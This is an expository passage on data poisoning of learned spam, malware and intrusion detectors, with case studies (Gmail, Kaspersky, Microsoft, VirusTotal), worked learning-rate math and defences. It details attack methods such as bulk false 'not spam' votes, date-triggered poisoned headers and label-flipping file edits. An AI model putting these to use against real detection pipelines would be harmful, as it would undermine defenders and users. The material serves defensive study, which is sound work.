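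The researchers looked for groups of accounts that voted similarly and found 1.1 million that criminals had probably taken over, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. This count doesn't show how much extra spam the accounts' votes let through.

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes the same practice at Gmail, whose defences he worked on. He writes that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate to mislead the filter. There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but he doesn't say how many false reports they involved or whether any succeeded. Together, the two accounts establish that spammers can submit false labels in bulk and think it worth doing, but not that the filters became worse.

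Bursztein recommends three precautions. The defender should limit how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or network addresses. Before releasing a new version of the filter, the defender should compare its decisions with the old version's on the same traffic. The defender should also require the new version to classify a fixed, carefully checked set of examples correctly.

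An attacker with enough accounts can get around the limit, since a million hijacked accounts can cast a million votes even at one vote each. Bursztein also warns against automatically punishing anyone whom users report, since attackers file reports too. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the ranking of CNN's app.

### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

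Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how the antivirus company Kaspersky poisoned one of its own models to test such precautions. The model, a neural network, examines the technical headers of emails and holds back suspicious emails until the company has updated its other filters. Its training labels are the verdicts of Kaspersky's anti-spam system on mail to customers who agreed to share data.

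The imagined attacker wanted to delay all mail from a rival company and would send obvious spam with headers like those of the rival's mail. The rest of the system would label these messages as spam, and the model would learn that such headers are suspicious. As in Nelson and colleagues' focused attack, the attacker controls only the content of the messages, and the model is misled even though their labels are correct.

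Plain imitation worked once poisoned messages exceeded about 5% of the training data. If the company trained on 100 million emails, the attacker would have to send more than five million, and the company would probably notice. In a second version, the poisoned headers also contained a marker found only in mail from the day the company would release the new model. Poisoning 0.1% of the training data, or 100,000 emails out of 100 million, was then enough to make the model treat the rival's mail as suspicious on that day.

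Precision (the share of the model's spam verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of spam it finds) barely changed in either case. One likely reason is that Kaspersky put the same proportion of poisoned messages into the test set as into the training set, as would happen if both came from the same stream of mail. The test therefore counted the model as correct when it classed the imitations as spam.

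Other checks also had problems. A fixed set of test examples goes out of date as mail changes. Standard statistical tests on large samples found significant differences even between two models trained on clean data, while tests on small samples often missed the few messages that the attack affected. Kaspersky then developed a test of whether the old and new models' score distributions on legitimate mail differ more than those of clean models normally do. The test detected most of the attacks.

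It did not detect an attack whose marker referred to a date a year ahead. No incoming mail contains the marker until that date, so releasing the model to a few customers first wouldn't reveal the problem either. The remaining option is to search the training data for possible markers.

This was a laboratory test on a model in commercial use. Kaspersky's engineers knew which features the model used and how its training data were collected, and they added the poisoned headers to the data themselves. They showed that the model would learn from these headers, but not that an outsider could deliver 100,000 such emails to the right customers undetected.

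### Antivirus verdicts that spread

Antivirus companies share files and verdicts because no company can analyse every new program itself. A false label can therefore pass from one company to another. In 2010, Kaspersky made ten harmless files and told the scanning service VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies were flagging them, according to a Reuters story quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Kaspersky Lab (2015) itself says it uploaded 20 files.

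The head of Dr.Web, a competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity about a similar experiment. Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory some slightly modified harmless files and said they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later about half of all products did. A defender who labels a file by counting how many products flag it may therefore be counting the same mistake several times.

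Attackers have exploited this weakness. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's automated system issued three detections that matched legitimate files, affecting hundreds of thousands of customers. Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. According to Jia and Batchelder, who worked there, someone had sent the system hundreds of harmless files the day before, each containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus programs look for. In slides from a talk, Batchelder and Jia (2013) report that attackers used the anonymity network Tor to submit both files and telemetry, the data that antivirus programs send back to their makers. False telemetry could also influence which files a company thinks worth analysing.

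The attackers didn't need to alter anything on customers' computers. Batchelder traced one wrong detection to printer software, according to an interview reported in iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals* (Kaspersky denies the allegation in the title). Someone had inserted malicious code into a copy of the software, and Microsoft had labelled that copy malicious. Microsoft's program then quarantined the genuine version too, because the two looked so similar. Over the following months, his team found thousands of other legitimate files that someone had altered in this way.

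Other companies had the same problem. AVG's former technology chief said waves of such files arrived about four times a year for four years and stopped in 2013, after the company installed special filters and improved its detection. Two anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky of running a campaign like this against its rivals. Kaspersky says that attackers misled its own products in 2012 and that nobody knows who was responsible. iTnews reports no evidence linking Kaspersky to the attack on Microsoft.

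Of these cases, the one at Microsoft is the clearest evidence that poisoning can do large-scale harm in practice. The attackers exploited a system that collected files, labelled them and automatically updated what customers' programs blocked, though it may have worked quite differently from a classifier that learns from statistics.

### Mislabelled malware in a training pipeline

Several studies from 2026 test poisoning on malware detectors that do use machine learning. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) simulated a defender who keeps adding new Windows programs to the training set. The attacker disguised malicious programs by adding harmless components, hoping the defender would label them harmless. The table shows results for the lightest and heaviest disguises.

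| Disguise | Poison in the training data | Malware caught | Harmless files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 94.7% | 3.2% |
| Lightest | 2.85% | 86.0% | 0.9% |
| Heaviest | 6.73% | 93.1% | 2.0% |

The lightest disguise damaged the detector most, although it contributed the fewest poisoned files. Dolejš and colleagues suggest that lightly disguised files lie closer to the boundary between the two classes, so mislabeling them distorts the detector more.

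But the fall in detection from 94.7% to 86.0% probably overstates the harm. After the attack, the detector also wrongly flagged far fewer harmless files, because its threshold for calling a file malicious had risen from 0.60 to 0.79. The chance that it would score a random malicious file above a random harmless one stayed at about 99.2%. A defender who lowered the threshold until the detector again flagged 3.2% of harmless files would probably recover much of the lost detection.

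The damage also depended on the false labels. When the defender labelled the disguised files correctly, performance stayed the same. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes the same dependence with a number $\tau$, the share of disguised samples that receive a false label. Every disguised sample is poison if $\tau = 1$, but if $\tau = 0$ the defender is in effect doing adversarial training, because the detector learns to recognize disguised malware.

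To keep poisoned files out of the training set, Dolejš and colleagues screened files with three classifiers. One examined the distribution of bytes in a file, another its text and the software libraries it used, and the third its structure. A file entered the training set only if all three agreed on it. This rule stopped 95.6% of the most heavily disguised files, compared with 94.2% for the structural classifier alone, but it let in only 84.5% of clean files. If 560,000 clean files arrived each day, a figure the paper cites for new malware, the defender would have to discard about 87,000 of them or check them by hand.

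The 95.6% figure also applies to the disguise that did little damage. Dolejš and colleagues say that the structural classifier recognizes the more damaging changes well too, but they give no comparable percentage for the lightest disguise. They tested a reduced set of 12,500 files in a laboratory, with a single round of poisoning, while real pipelines retrain repeatedly. They also assumed that the poisoned files carry the false labels that do the damage.

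### When the labels come from antivirus products

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) shows one way an attacker could get those false labels. Developers of learned detectors often take their labels from antivirus products. These products often look for specific byte sequences, while learned detectors use features of the whole file. A tiny change can therefore reverse the antivirus label while barely changing those features. If the detector trains on enough altered copies of a program, it learns the wrong label for the original as well.

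The experiment used a collection of 241,070 files, 13 antivirus products to supply labels, and eight detectors of different designs. The attack aimed to make the detectors miss 30 malicious programs and flag 30 harmless ones. The detectors misclassified an average of 56% of these original programs when the training data contained five altered copies of each, and 92% when it contained 100.

The paper's figure of 100 copies, or 0.06% of the training data, is for a single target. The experiment poisoned all 60 targets at once, which took 3.7% of the training data. Even so, the average score on clean files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. Six existing defences reduced the 92% only to between 82% and 87%. Most of them look for training examples that stand out from the rest, but these copies closely resemble normal programs.

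Yang and colleagues then tested part of the attack on the real VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of more than 70 products. They changed thirty harmless programs that no product had flagged, and afterward an average of 25.9 products flagged each one. Builders of training sets commonly treat a file as malicious if about ten products flag it, so an attacker can get a harmless program labeled malicious. The reverse attack only partly worked. The average number of products that flagged the malicious programs fell from 52.4 to 29.4, which is still far too many for anyone to label them harmless.

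The altered copies can change a detector only if they get into someone's training set. The study assumed they would and put them there itself. Unusual files do reach shared collections. AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, records that someone used a code-altering tool to make many variants of one ransomware program, and that products still assigned them to the same family even though some could not run. But a developer who removes near-identical files before training would discard most of the 100 copies. Yang and colleagues recommend doing this, recording where each file came from, and running a program to check its behaviour when its label changes suddenly or the products disagree.

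### Attacks on drift detectors

Some defenders use a drift detector to pick out the new files that look least like the training data, and have analysts label only those. This saves work, but it also lets an attacker influence which files the defender learns from.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studied attacks on a malware classifier combined with a drift detector. Analysts would inspect the 500 files that the detector ranked as most unusual each month, and one test month had 6,212 Windows files. The study assumed that analysts labelled every file correctly. The attacker added a marker to harmless programs, so that the classifier would learn to associate the marker with harmlessness, and later added the same marker to malware. The attack succeeded only if the classifier passed the malware and the detector did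 not rank it among the 500 files to be inspected.

The attack nearly always worked against the classifier alone. With 1,000 poisoned Windows files in the training data and the largest changes allowed, the classifier let through 91% to 100% of the marked malware. Adding more poison sometimes made the attack less successful when a drift detector was used alongside the classifier.

This happens because one type of drift detector compresses each file into a short list of numbers, from which it must be able to reconstruct the file, and measures how far those numbers are from the centre of each class. To reconstruct many marked programs, the detector has to keep them distinct, and there is little room for that near the centre of the harmless class. Training therefore moves the marked programs outward. Marked malware moves with them, so it looks more unusual and goes to an analyst. In one configuration,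 the marked malware's average distance from the centre doubled when the number of poisoned files rose from 100 to 1,000. In some others, the distance hardly changed or fell, so a defender can't rely on this effect.

An attacker also faces conflicting requirements when the defender selects training programs by drift. The poisoned programs must look unusual enough for the defender to select them, but the marked malware must later look ordinary enough to avoid inspection.

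The attacks sometimes failed in these laboratory tests, even though the conditions favoured the attacker. Every file added to the training set was poisoned, and the attacker knew a tenth of the defender's original data. In the experiments with Android apps, the attacker could also add any feature to an app without having to show that the app would still run.

A drift detector isn't a good alarm for poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested one on network traffic from internet-connected devices. Only a few of its alarms coincided with poisoned data, and when the attacker poisoned the labels, the alarms had no clear overlap with the poisoning.

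## How quickly a defender should trust new data

A defender who can't reliably pick out poisoned data can still decide how much each new message changes the filter. Large changes help the filter keep up with new kinds of mail, but they also let a few hostile messages move it a long way. The filter is harder to poison if each message hardly changes it, but it then goes out of date.

### The trade-off in one dimension

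Consider a filter that judges each message by a single number $x$, such as its length. It accepts a message if $x$ lies within a distance $r$ of a centre $c$. It then moves the centre a fraction $\eta$, the learning rate, of the way towards the message:

$$c \leftarrow c + \eta(x - c)$$

Suppose the typical legitimate message moves by $v$ per update as people's habits change. The filter falls behind until each update closes as much of the gap as the drift opens. An update closes $\eta L$ of a gap $L$, so the gap stops growing when $\eta L = v$, which leaves the filter with a lag of $v/\eta$.

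Now suppose an attacker sends a burst of $k$ messages. They have the most effect at the edge, a distance $r$ from the centre, because the filter ignores anything farther out. Each one moves the centre by $\eta r$, and the edge moves with it, so the burst shifts the centre by $k\eta r$. If the attacker pushes against the direction of the drift, the two errors add up:

$$E(\eta) = \frac{v}{\eta} + k\eta r$$

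Setting the derivative, $-v/\eta^2 + kr$, to zero gives the best learning rate and the lowest total error:

$$\eta^* = \sqrt{\frac{v}{kr}}, \qquad E(\eta^*) = 2\sqrt{vkr}$$

With $v = 0.001r$ and a burst of ten messages, the best rate is 0.01:

| Learning rate | Lag | Shift from the burst | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | $1r$ | $0.01r$ | $1.01r$ |
| 0.005 | $0.2r$ | $0.05r$ | $0.25r$ |
| 0.01 | $0.1r$ | $0.1r$ | $0.2r$ |
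| 0.02 | $0.05r$ | $0.2r$ | $0.25r$ |
| 0.1 | $0.01r$ | $1r$ | $1.01r$ |

The defender doesn't need to know the best rate exactly, since doubling or halving it raises the total error by only a quarter. Larger bursts call for slower learning, but they also raise the lowest possible error, which reaches $r$ when $k = r/4v$, or 250 messages here. Against a larger burst, no fixed learning rate can guarantee that the filter still accepts the typical legitimate message.

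Slow learning also makes the damage last longer, because legitimate messages pull the centre back at the same rate $\eta$. The shift halves about every 69 messages at a rate of 0.01 and every 690 at a rate of 0.001. The total shift, summed over all later messages, is $kr$ at any learning rate. A low rate therefore helps most when the attacker has to push the centre past a certain point, and less when every small error harms the defender.

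### Steady poisoning

An attacker can also keep sending hostile messages indefinitely. Suppose the legitimate messages all lie at 0, and a share $\varepsilon$ of the accepted messages is hostile and lies at the edge, $c + r$. On average, each accepted message then changes the centre by

$$\eta\,[\varepsilon r - (1-\varepsilon)c]$$

The centre stops moving when the bracket is zero, at

$$c^* = \frac{\varepsilon r}{1-\varepsilon}$$

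The final distance in this result doesn't depend on the learning rate. If 5% of accepted messages are hostile, the centre ends up $0.053r$ away from the legitimate mail, and at 20% it ends up $0.25r$ away. The learning rate only determines how soon it gets there. With 5% hostile, the centre covers half the distance in about 73 messages at a learning rate of 0.01 and about 730 at 0.001.

If more than half the accepted messages are hostile, the resting point lies beyond $r$, but the centre doesn't settle there because once it passes $r$, the filter rejects all legitimate messages and learns only from the attacker. The attacker can then move the centre by $\eta r$ per message without limit. If 60% of accepted messages are hostile, the centre passes $r$ after about 275 messages at a learning rate of 0.01 and 2,750 at a rate of 0.001. Slower learning gives the defender more time to notice the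 attack, but this helps only if someone is monitoring the filter.

In practice, legitimate messages are spread out, so a shifted filter starts rejecting some of them before the centre has moved by $r$. Hostile messages then make up a larger share of the messages it still learns from, so the runaway can begin even if less than half the incoming mail is hostile.

### The same limits in an intrusion detector

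Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, prove similar results for a method that security systems use. Their detector represents each request to a web server as a point in a space with many dimensions. It flags a request as an attack if its point is too far from the average of the last $n$ accepted requests. Each newly accepted request replaces either an old request or a share of the average, so the learning rate is $1/n$.

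If the attacker supplies all the new data, $i$ hostile requests move the centre by $i/n$ times the radius $r$ when the detector uses a fixed window of $n$ requests. If the detector instead starts with $n$ requests and keeps all its data, the centre moves by at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ radii, because each new request counts for less than the one before. With $n = 1000$, moving the centre by three radii takes 3,000 hostile requests with a fixed window and at least 19,000 with unlimited memory. But a detector with unlimited memory can't follow drift. If legitimate traffic moves steadily, the average of everything seen so far lags by half the total movement, so the lag keeps growing.

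If the attacker controls only a share $\nu$ of the traffic and the detector accepts all legitimate requests, the expected shift never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, the same limit as in one dimension. To prevent the runaway, Kloft and Laskov add a safeguard that watches how many legitimate requests the detector rejects. If the share exceeds a limit $\alpha$, the defender reloads a safe earlier version and temporarily stops updating. The expected shift is then at most

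$$\frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

radii. With 5% hostile traffic and a limit of 0.5%, this is 0.058, compared with 0.053 if the detector never rejected legitimate requests.

They tested the theory on 2,950 normal requests to a research institute's web server and on 20 kinds of attack. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so by their theory an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. For one attack predicted to need 15.2%, poisoning failed at 14% of traffic and succeeded at 16%. *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), their shorter paper on the same work, concludes that a detector with a fixed window isn't secure unless something limits the attacker's access to its data.

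The safeguard has weaker support. The researchers estimated the rejection rate on 500 held-out requests, so a limit of 0.5% is only two or three requests, and a busy site would need a much larger sample. Their bounds also assume that the average legitimate request stays the same. The bounds cover the damage from poisoning but not the lag that updating is meant to reduce.

The one-dimensional filter also has a fixed radius, a constant drift and no labels, whereas a spam filter learns from both spam and legitimate mail. Its biggest simplification is probably that it learns only one feature, while real filters learn many at once, some from very few examples. In the dictionary attack, for example, even when hostile messages were only 1% of the total, they made up far more than half of the examples for rare words.

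### When learning survives poisoning

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask a more general question: if an attacker poisons some of the batches a model learns from, does the model's error still go to zero in the long run? In continual learning, a model trains on one batch of data (a "task") after another and usually can't return to old ones. After batch $t$, the defender chooses the model $w_t$ that minimizes

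$$\text{loss on batch } t + \tfrac{1}{2}\|w - w_{t-1}\|_{H_t}^2$$

The second term penalizes moving away from the previous model, and the matrix $H_t$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a single number to learn, this is the one-dimensional filter's update with $\eta = 1/(1+H)$, so $H = 99$ gives a learning rate of 0.01.

They treat the contest as a zero-sum game over the model's excess risk, meaning how much worse it does on all batches so far than the best possible model. The defender picks $H_t$ to minimize this risk, and the attacker picks the changes to the data, $\delta_t$, to maximize it:

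$$\min_{H_t}\ \max_{\delta_t}\ \text{Risk}_t(w_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\|\delta_t\|^2 \le M$$

An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned batches grows in proportion to the total number of batches $T$, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed number $K$. An attack is unbounded if the budget $M$ for each poisoned batch grows at least in proportion to $T$, and bounded if it grows more slowly. The attacker can either shift the data consistently or add noise that averages to zero.

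| Poisoned batches | Budget per batch | Kind of change | Does the error go to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded or unbounded | Shift | No guarantee possible |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Noise | No guarantee possible |
| Frequent | Bounded | Noise | Yes |
| Infrequent | Bounded or unbounded | Shift or noise | Yes, with verification |

The proof for frequent shifts uses a model with one number to learn. The attacker adds the same amount $\Delta$ to every batch. If the model's initial error is $e_0$ and the learning rates are $\eta_1, \eta_2, \dots$, its average error after $T$ batches is

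$$e_T = \Delta + (e_0 - \Delta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t)$$

Every schedule of learning rates has at least one of two problems. If the defender keeps learning, the product goes to zero and the error goes to $\Delta$. If the defender lowers the learning rate so quickly that the product stays above zero, the model never fully corrects its initial error, even without an attack.

Noise is easier to deal with because it averages out. If the model weights $T$ batches equally, noise with a budget of $M$ adds about $M/T$ to the squared error, which goes to zero if $M$ grows more slowly than $T$. Hu and Duan also calculate which penalties best limit the effect of such noise by making the model less sensitive where the attacker would concentrate it.

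One proposal for infrequent attacks is to check each batch against the one before it. A large jump in the model may mean either that the new batch is poisoned or that a clean batch is correcting earlier poison. The detection score therefore combines the last two updates to cancel the influence of everything earlier. If the score is too high, at least one of the two batches is suspect, so the defender discards both updates and returns to the model before them.

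With this check, the error shrinks in proportion to $K^2/T$, so if the number of poisoned batches doubles, the defender needs four times as many batches in total to reach the same error. The proof assumes a linear model, an attacker who changes only the labels, and enough useful data in the batches. It also assumes that the correct model never changes, which lets the defender rely more and more on old data. If the correct model drifted, the defender would again lag behind it.

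In an experiment on image recognition, ten of 100 batches were poisoned. The check caught every attack, and the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained without any poison. For these numbers $K^2/T$ is 1, so the theorem guarantees very little, and the method did much better than the guarantee.

### How one batch can do lasting harm

A single bad batch can still affect a model long after it has trained on newer data. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who can alter only one batch and knows nothing about the model or the other batches. The model learned to recognize ten kinds of object in five batches of two. In the third batch, the attacker blurred all the training images of one kind but left the labels correct. The table gives the accuracy on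 clean test images after all five batches.

| Kinds of object | No attack | Third batch poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| In the first two batches | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| In the third batch | 50.2% | 41.9% |
| In the last two batches | 63.9% | 50.2% |

The poisoned batch damaged what the model had already learned and what it learned afterwards. In a model trained on the same images all at once, the attack lowered accuracy only on the poisoned batch. A model that learns in sequence sees the poisoned batch alone, with no clean examples of other objects to correct it.

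The harm to later batches depends on the training method. With another standard method, the same attack slightly improved accuracy on the last two batches, though that method did poorly even without poison. The attacker also had to alter nearly all the images of the chosen kind, which is easier if one supplier provides the whole batch.

Slower learning again changed the harm without removing it. When Pawlak and colleagues made the penalty for forgetting old material ten times larger, the loss on later batches fell from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but the loss on earlier batches rose from 3.1 to 7.1 points.

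### Quarantine and limits per source

Since the learning rate alone can't solve the problem, defenders also control which data reach the filter and which updates reach users.

Quarantine means holding new data for a while before learning from them. In the one-dimensional filter, a delay of $Q$ updates adds $vQ$ to the lag. During the delay, the defender may find some of the hostile messages, which reduces $k$ and $\varepsilon$. If inspection removes half of a burst of ten, the lowest total error, not counting the delay, falls from $0.2r$ to $0.14r$. With $v = 0.001r$, the quarantine is worthwhile if it lasts no more than 58 updates. If a new attack needs an urgent response, the defender can block it with a hand-written rule while the data are in quarantine.

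The evidence for quarantining new data is mostly reasoning. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing traffic for perhaps 24 hours, until there is enough to measure the rejection rate reliably. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes an attack that makes malicious edits to Wikipedia just before a snapshot, and proposes holding each snapshot back and applying the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. According to the paper, even one day should help considerably, because the edits otherwise need to survive only a few minutes. A delay would help less with rarely edited articles, languages with few moderators, and changes that look valid to a human reader.

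Per-source limits also reduce $k$ and $\varepsilon$, without adding a delay. If a limit cuts the largest possible burst from ten messages to an average of 2.5, the defender can learn twice as fast and still halve the total error. This practice has the best support of any here, because poisoning failed in Kloft and Laskov's experiment when the attacker's share of traffic fell just below the predicted threshold. But a limit does little against an attacker who controls many sources, as with votes from hijacked accounts.

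### Trusted holdout sets

A trusted holdout set is a set of checked examples, like the one Bursztein recommends, that the filter never trains on. Testing each new version on it before release limits how far the centre can move in total and can stop the runaway, but it doesn't change the lag or the effect of each hostile message.

The set has to come from somewhere other than the incoming data. In Pawlak and colleagues' experiments, the defender set aside part of each new batch for testing, so the test images were poisoned too. The model's accuracy on them looked reasonable, but its accuracy on clean images was much lower. Storing 2,000 clean examples from earlier batches and training on them along with the new data almost eliminated the harm to other batches. This protection depends on the stored examples staying clean. In Hu and Duan's experiments, a method that stores old examples resisted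 occasional shifts fairly well but did worse than the penalty methods under frequent noise.

A defender also needs to measure errors on each class separately. *Online AutoML* tested several classifiers on network traffic after giving 40% of the training examples wrong labels. A simple decision tree had an accuracy of 94.2% with or without the wrong labels. Its other scores match those of a classifier that puts everything in the largest class, so it had apparently learned nothing that wrong labels could damage. The accuracy of two methods that adapt more readily fell from 90% to 19% and from 94% to 29%.

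Sets of checked examples go out of date, so the defender has to keep adding newly checked ones. Otherwise the defender may reject a good update because it fits current mail better than last year's.

SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, the description of a 2026 conference talk, outlines such a gate for a classifier that screens requests to AI models. A retrained version goes into use only if it still catches enough harmful requests and wrongly blocks few enough harmless ones. The description gives no measurements of how well the gate works against poisoning.

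### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, a few users get the new filter before everyone else. This limits how many people a bad update affects, though it changes neither term of the trade-off. If 1% of users have the new filter for a day and the problem shows up that day, the other 99% never experience it. They also wait a day longer for good updates, which adds to their lag just as quarantine does. The case for staged release is based more on this arithmetic than on experiments, and it fails if the poison takes effect only on a later date, as in Kaspersky's test.

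Rollback returns the filter to an earlier version. It removes the shift $k\eta r$ if the defender goes back far enough, but going back $B$ updates adds up to $vB$ to the lag until the filter catches up. With $v = 0.001r$, undoing 100 updates can add $0.1r$ to the lag, which is as far as the whole burst of ten messages shifted the filter at the best learning rate. Rollback therefore adds little lag if the defender notices the poison soon, but can add much more if that takes months.

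How quickly a defender should trust new data also depends on how well the defender can detect poisoning. Pawlak and colleagues propose saving a copy of the model before it trains on each batch, then comparing its internal responses before and after. With their simplest threshold, this method caught 60% of the batches in which half the classes were poisoned, and it wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean batches. If 80 of 1,000 batches were poisoned in this way, the defender would catch 48, miss 32 and discard about 20 clean ones.

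A defender might prefer to remove only the poison's influence and keep everything else the model has learned. Machine unlearning methods attempt this by adjusting a trained model to behave as if it had never seen certain examples. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) concludes that these methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer little advantage over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) found that their success varies greatly with the type of attack, even when the defender knows exactly which examples are poisoned.

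Usually the defender knows only some of the poisoned examples, and then even retraining from scratch can fail. In the experiments of *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data, and removing 80% of the manipulated examples before retraining did not eliminate the harm. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) explain that the new model learns the same hidden response to the attacker's marker from the poison left in the data. Their unlearning method, designed for cases where the defender has found only part of the poison, lowered the model's accuracy by 1.4 points on average, compared with 5.7 for the method it builds on. Without a method that works on the specific attack, a defender who finds some poison in a batch is safer discarding the whole batch. That requires a record of which data went into each version of the filter.

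## Spam filters and spammers since 1998

The update loop is unusually well documented for spam. Bruce Guenter has saved the mail sent to a set of trap addresses since early 1998, and the developers of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, have published each version of its rules. Researchers can therefore run old filters on new spam and vice versa, much as biologists test frozen phages against bacteria from other dates.

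### Moves and countermoves

Fawcett describes early spam as easy to recognize because it used fixed subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!". Mail servers also consulted blocklists, shared lists of computers that send spam. Spammers responded by sending through other people's machines, at first servers that forwarded mail for anyone and later botnets, which are networks of infected computers. In 2002, so many unprotected servers came online in Asia, mainly Korea and China, that some internet providers briefly blocked all mail from certain Asian countries.

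Hand-written rules then searched the text for tell-tale words, so spammers disguised those words with added punctuation and code. Some filters responded by removing these additions before checking the text, and counted them as further evidence of spam.

From 2002, developers turned to Bayesian filters such as SpamBayes. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalls that these filters worked for several years, which made their authors lazy. Spammers padded their messages with random words, which he considers a waste of time. They did better by putting the text where the filter couldn't read it, in images, PDF files and pictures made of typed characters.

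This worked because only part of a Bayesian filter learns. A parser with fixed rules first splits the message into words, which the filter then scores. Every copy of the program splits messages the same way, so spammers could find the parser's weaknesses by trial and error. Retraining doesn't help, because the learning part never receives the hidden words. In Microsoft's *How long does a spam run last, anyways?* (2006), a filter analyst described the shift from text to images, and Kaspersky also identified graphical tricks as the defining feature of spam in 2006.

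Filters also gave more weight to the sender. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam* that Google keeps a reputation score for each sending address and domain, based on its own verdicts and on users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". New standards also let Google check whether a message came from the domain it named. Spammers responded by opening thousands of accounts at reputable free mail services, getting other people to solve the puzzles meant to keep programs out.

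A large provider can learn from the clicks of millions of users, but those users mark only the filter's mistakes, and many never mark anything. Google therefore has to guess the labels of most messages. Taylor and colleagues warn that if fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, most copies could enter the training set as legitimate mail. Spammers made this worse by using hijacked accounts to vote that their own spam was legitimate.

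Some features of spam change much faster than others. Taylor and colleagues call the move to free mail services slow, but say that a phishing campaign's source and wording can change every hour. In Microsoft's *How long does the average spam outbreak last?* (2007), an analyst counted 18 bursts of spam since the previous October, which lasted about 3.5 days on average, with a new one starting every eight days. A filter that takes a week to learn a campaign's wording would usually learn it too late, but a rule against the underlying technique could stay useful for much longer.

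### Old filters on new spam

SpamAssassin checks each message against several hundred rules, each of which looks for one feature, such as a misspelling of "Viagra". Every match adds to a score, and the filter normally marks a message as spam if the total exceeds 5.

For *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six releases of the filter, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2,223,353 messages that Guenter's traps received between 1998 and early 2010. They turned off the blocklist rules because old copies of the lists weren't always available.

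One measure was how many of each release's new rules an average message matched in each year. For every release except the last, which had only just come out, this number fell after the release date. Another measure was which release had the most rules matching each message. Apart from the oldest, which had no earlier release to compete with, each release did best on spam from the year before it came out. Release 3.2.0, which came out in January 2007, was the best match for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

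One would expect a peak in the year before release, since developers write rules for spam they have already seen. In terms of the two-trick game, each release resembles a best response to the previous year's spam.

The release that matches the most rules doesn't necessarily catch the most spam, because a release with more rules has more chances to match. Release 3.2.0 had 636 rules, compared with 500 in the previous release studied and 475 in the next. Guerra and colleagues got similar results when they compared total scores, but a longer list of rules can raise those too.

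They also recorded which releases would have classed each message as spam, and sorted the messages into four groups. The table gives the share of each group that the releases caught.

| Group | Share of all messages | Four releases, 2002–2005 | Release 3.2.0 (2007) | Release 3.3.0 (2009) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by all releases | 41% | 57–88% | 98% | 97% |
| Caught from 2007 on | 36% | 2–22% | 100% | 99% |
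| Caught only in 2009 | 12% | 1–20% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly missed | 11% | 2–17% | 33% | 0% |

With the groups weighted by size, the 2002 release would have caught about 30% of the whole archive, the 2005 release 44% and the 2009 release 87%. The later releases had an advantage because their developers could study most of this spam before writing the rules.

All four groups were present in every period. At the end of the record, the first group still made up about 20% of the spam. The second made up almost half, even though two releases in a row had caught nearly all of it. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers rely on old bulk-mail software or still believe in the old techniques. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer, who answers the filter with the disguise that works with the least effort, is therefore a poor model of spammers as a whole.

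Developers seem to have written rules mainly for kinds of spam that made up at least a tenth of the total, so rarer tricks can get through. The group of spam that the filters mostly missed was common in the early years, fell below a tenth in 2001, and was growing slightly again by the end of the period.

Spammers may also have returned to a tactic they had abandoned. Release 3.3.0 dropped 253 of the rules in release 3.2.0. In 2010, 3.3.0 was the best match for 60% of spam, but the share that 3.2.0 matched best had risen to more than 15%. Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had noticed that the newer release was worse at detecting this kind of spam, and recommend combining old and new filters. But their figures for 2010 cover only January and February.

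### Extinction and coexistence

Pu and Webb (2006), in *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, had already used SpamAssassin's rules to track individual spam techniques in the same archive. Some techniques became extinct, declining to almost nothing. Others coexisted with the filter, as spammers kept using them even though it detected them. The rest followed more complex patterns.

Guerra and colleagues added the dates of the rules, which let them compare how common a feature was before and after SpamAssassin began to look for it. These are some of the largest changes they found:

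| Feature | Release with the rule | Share of spam before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 or earlier | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sender's greeting suggests a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Sender's greeting consists of four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

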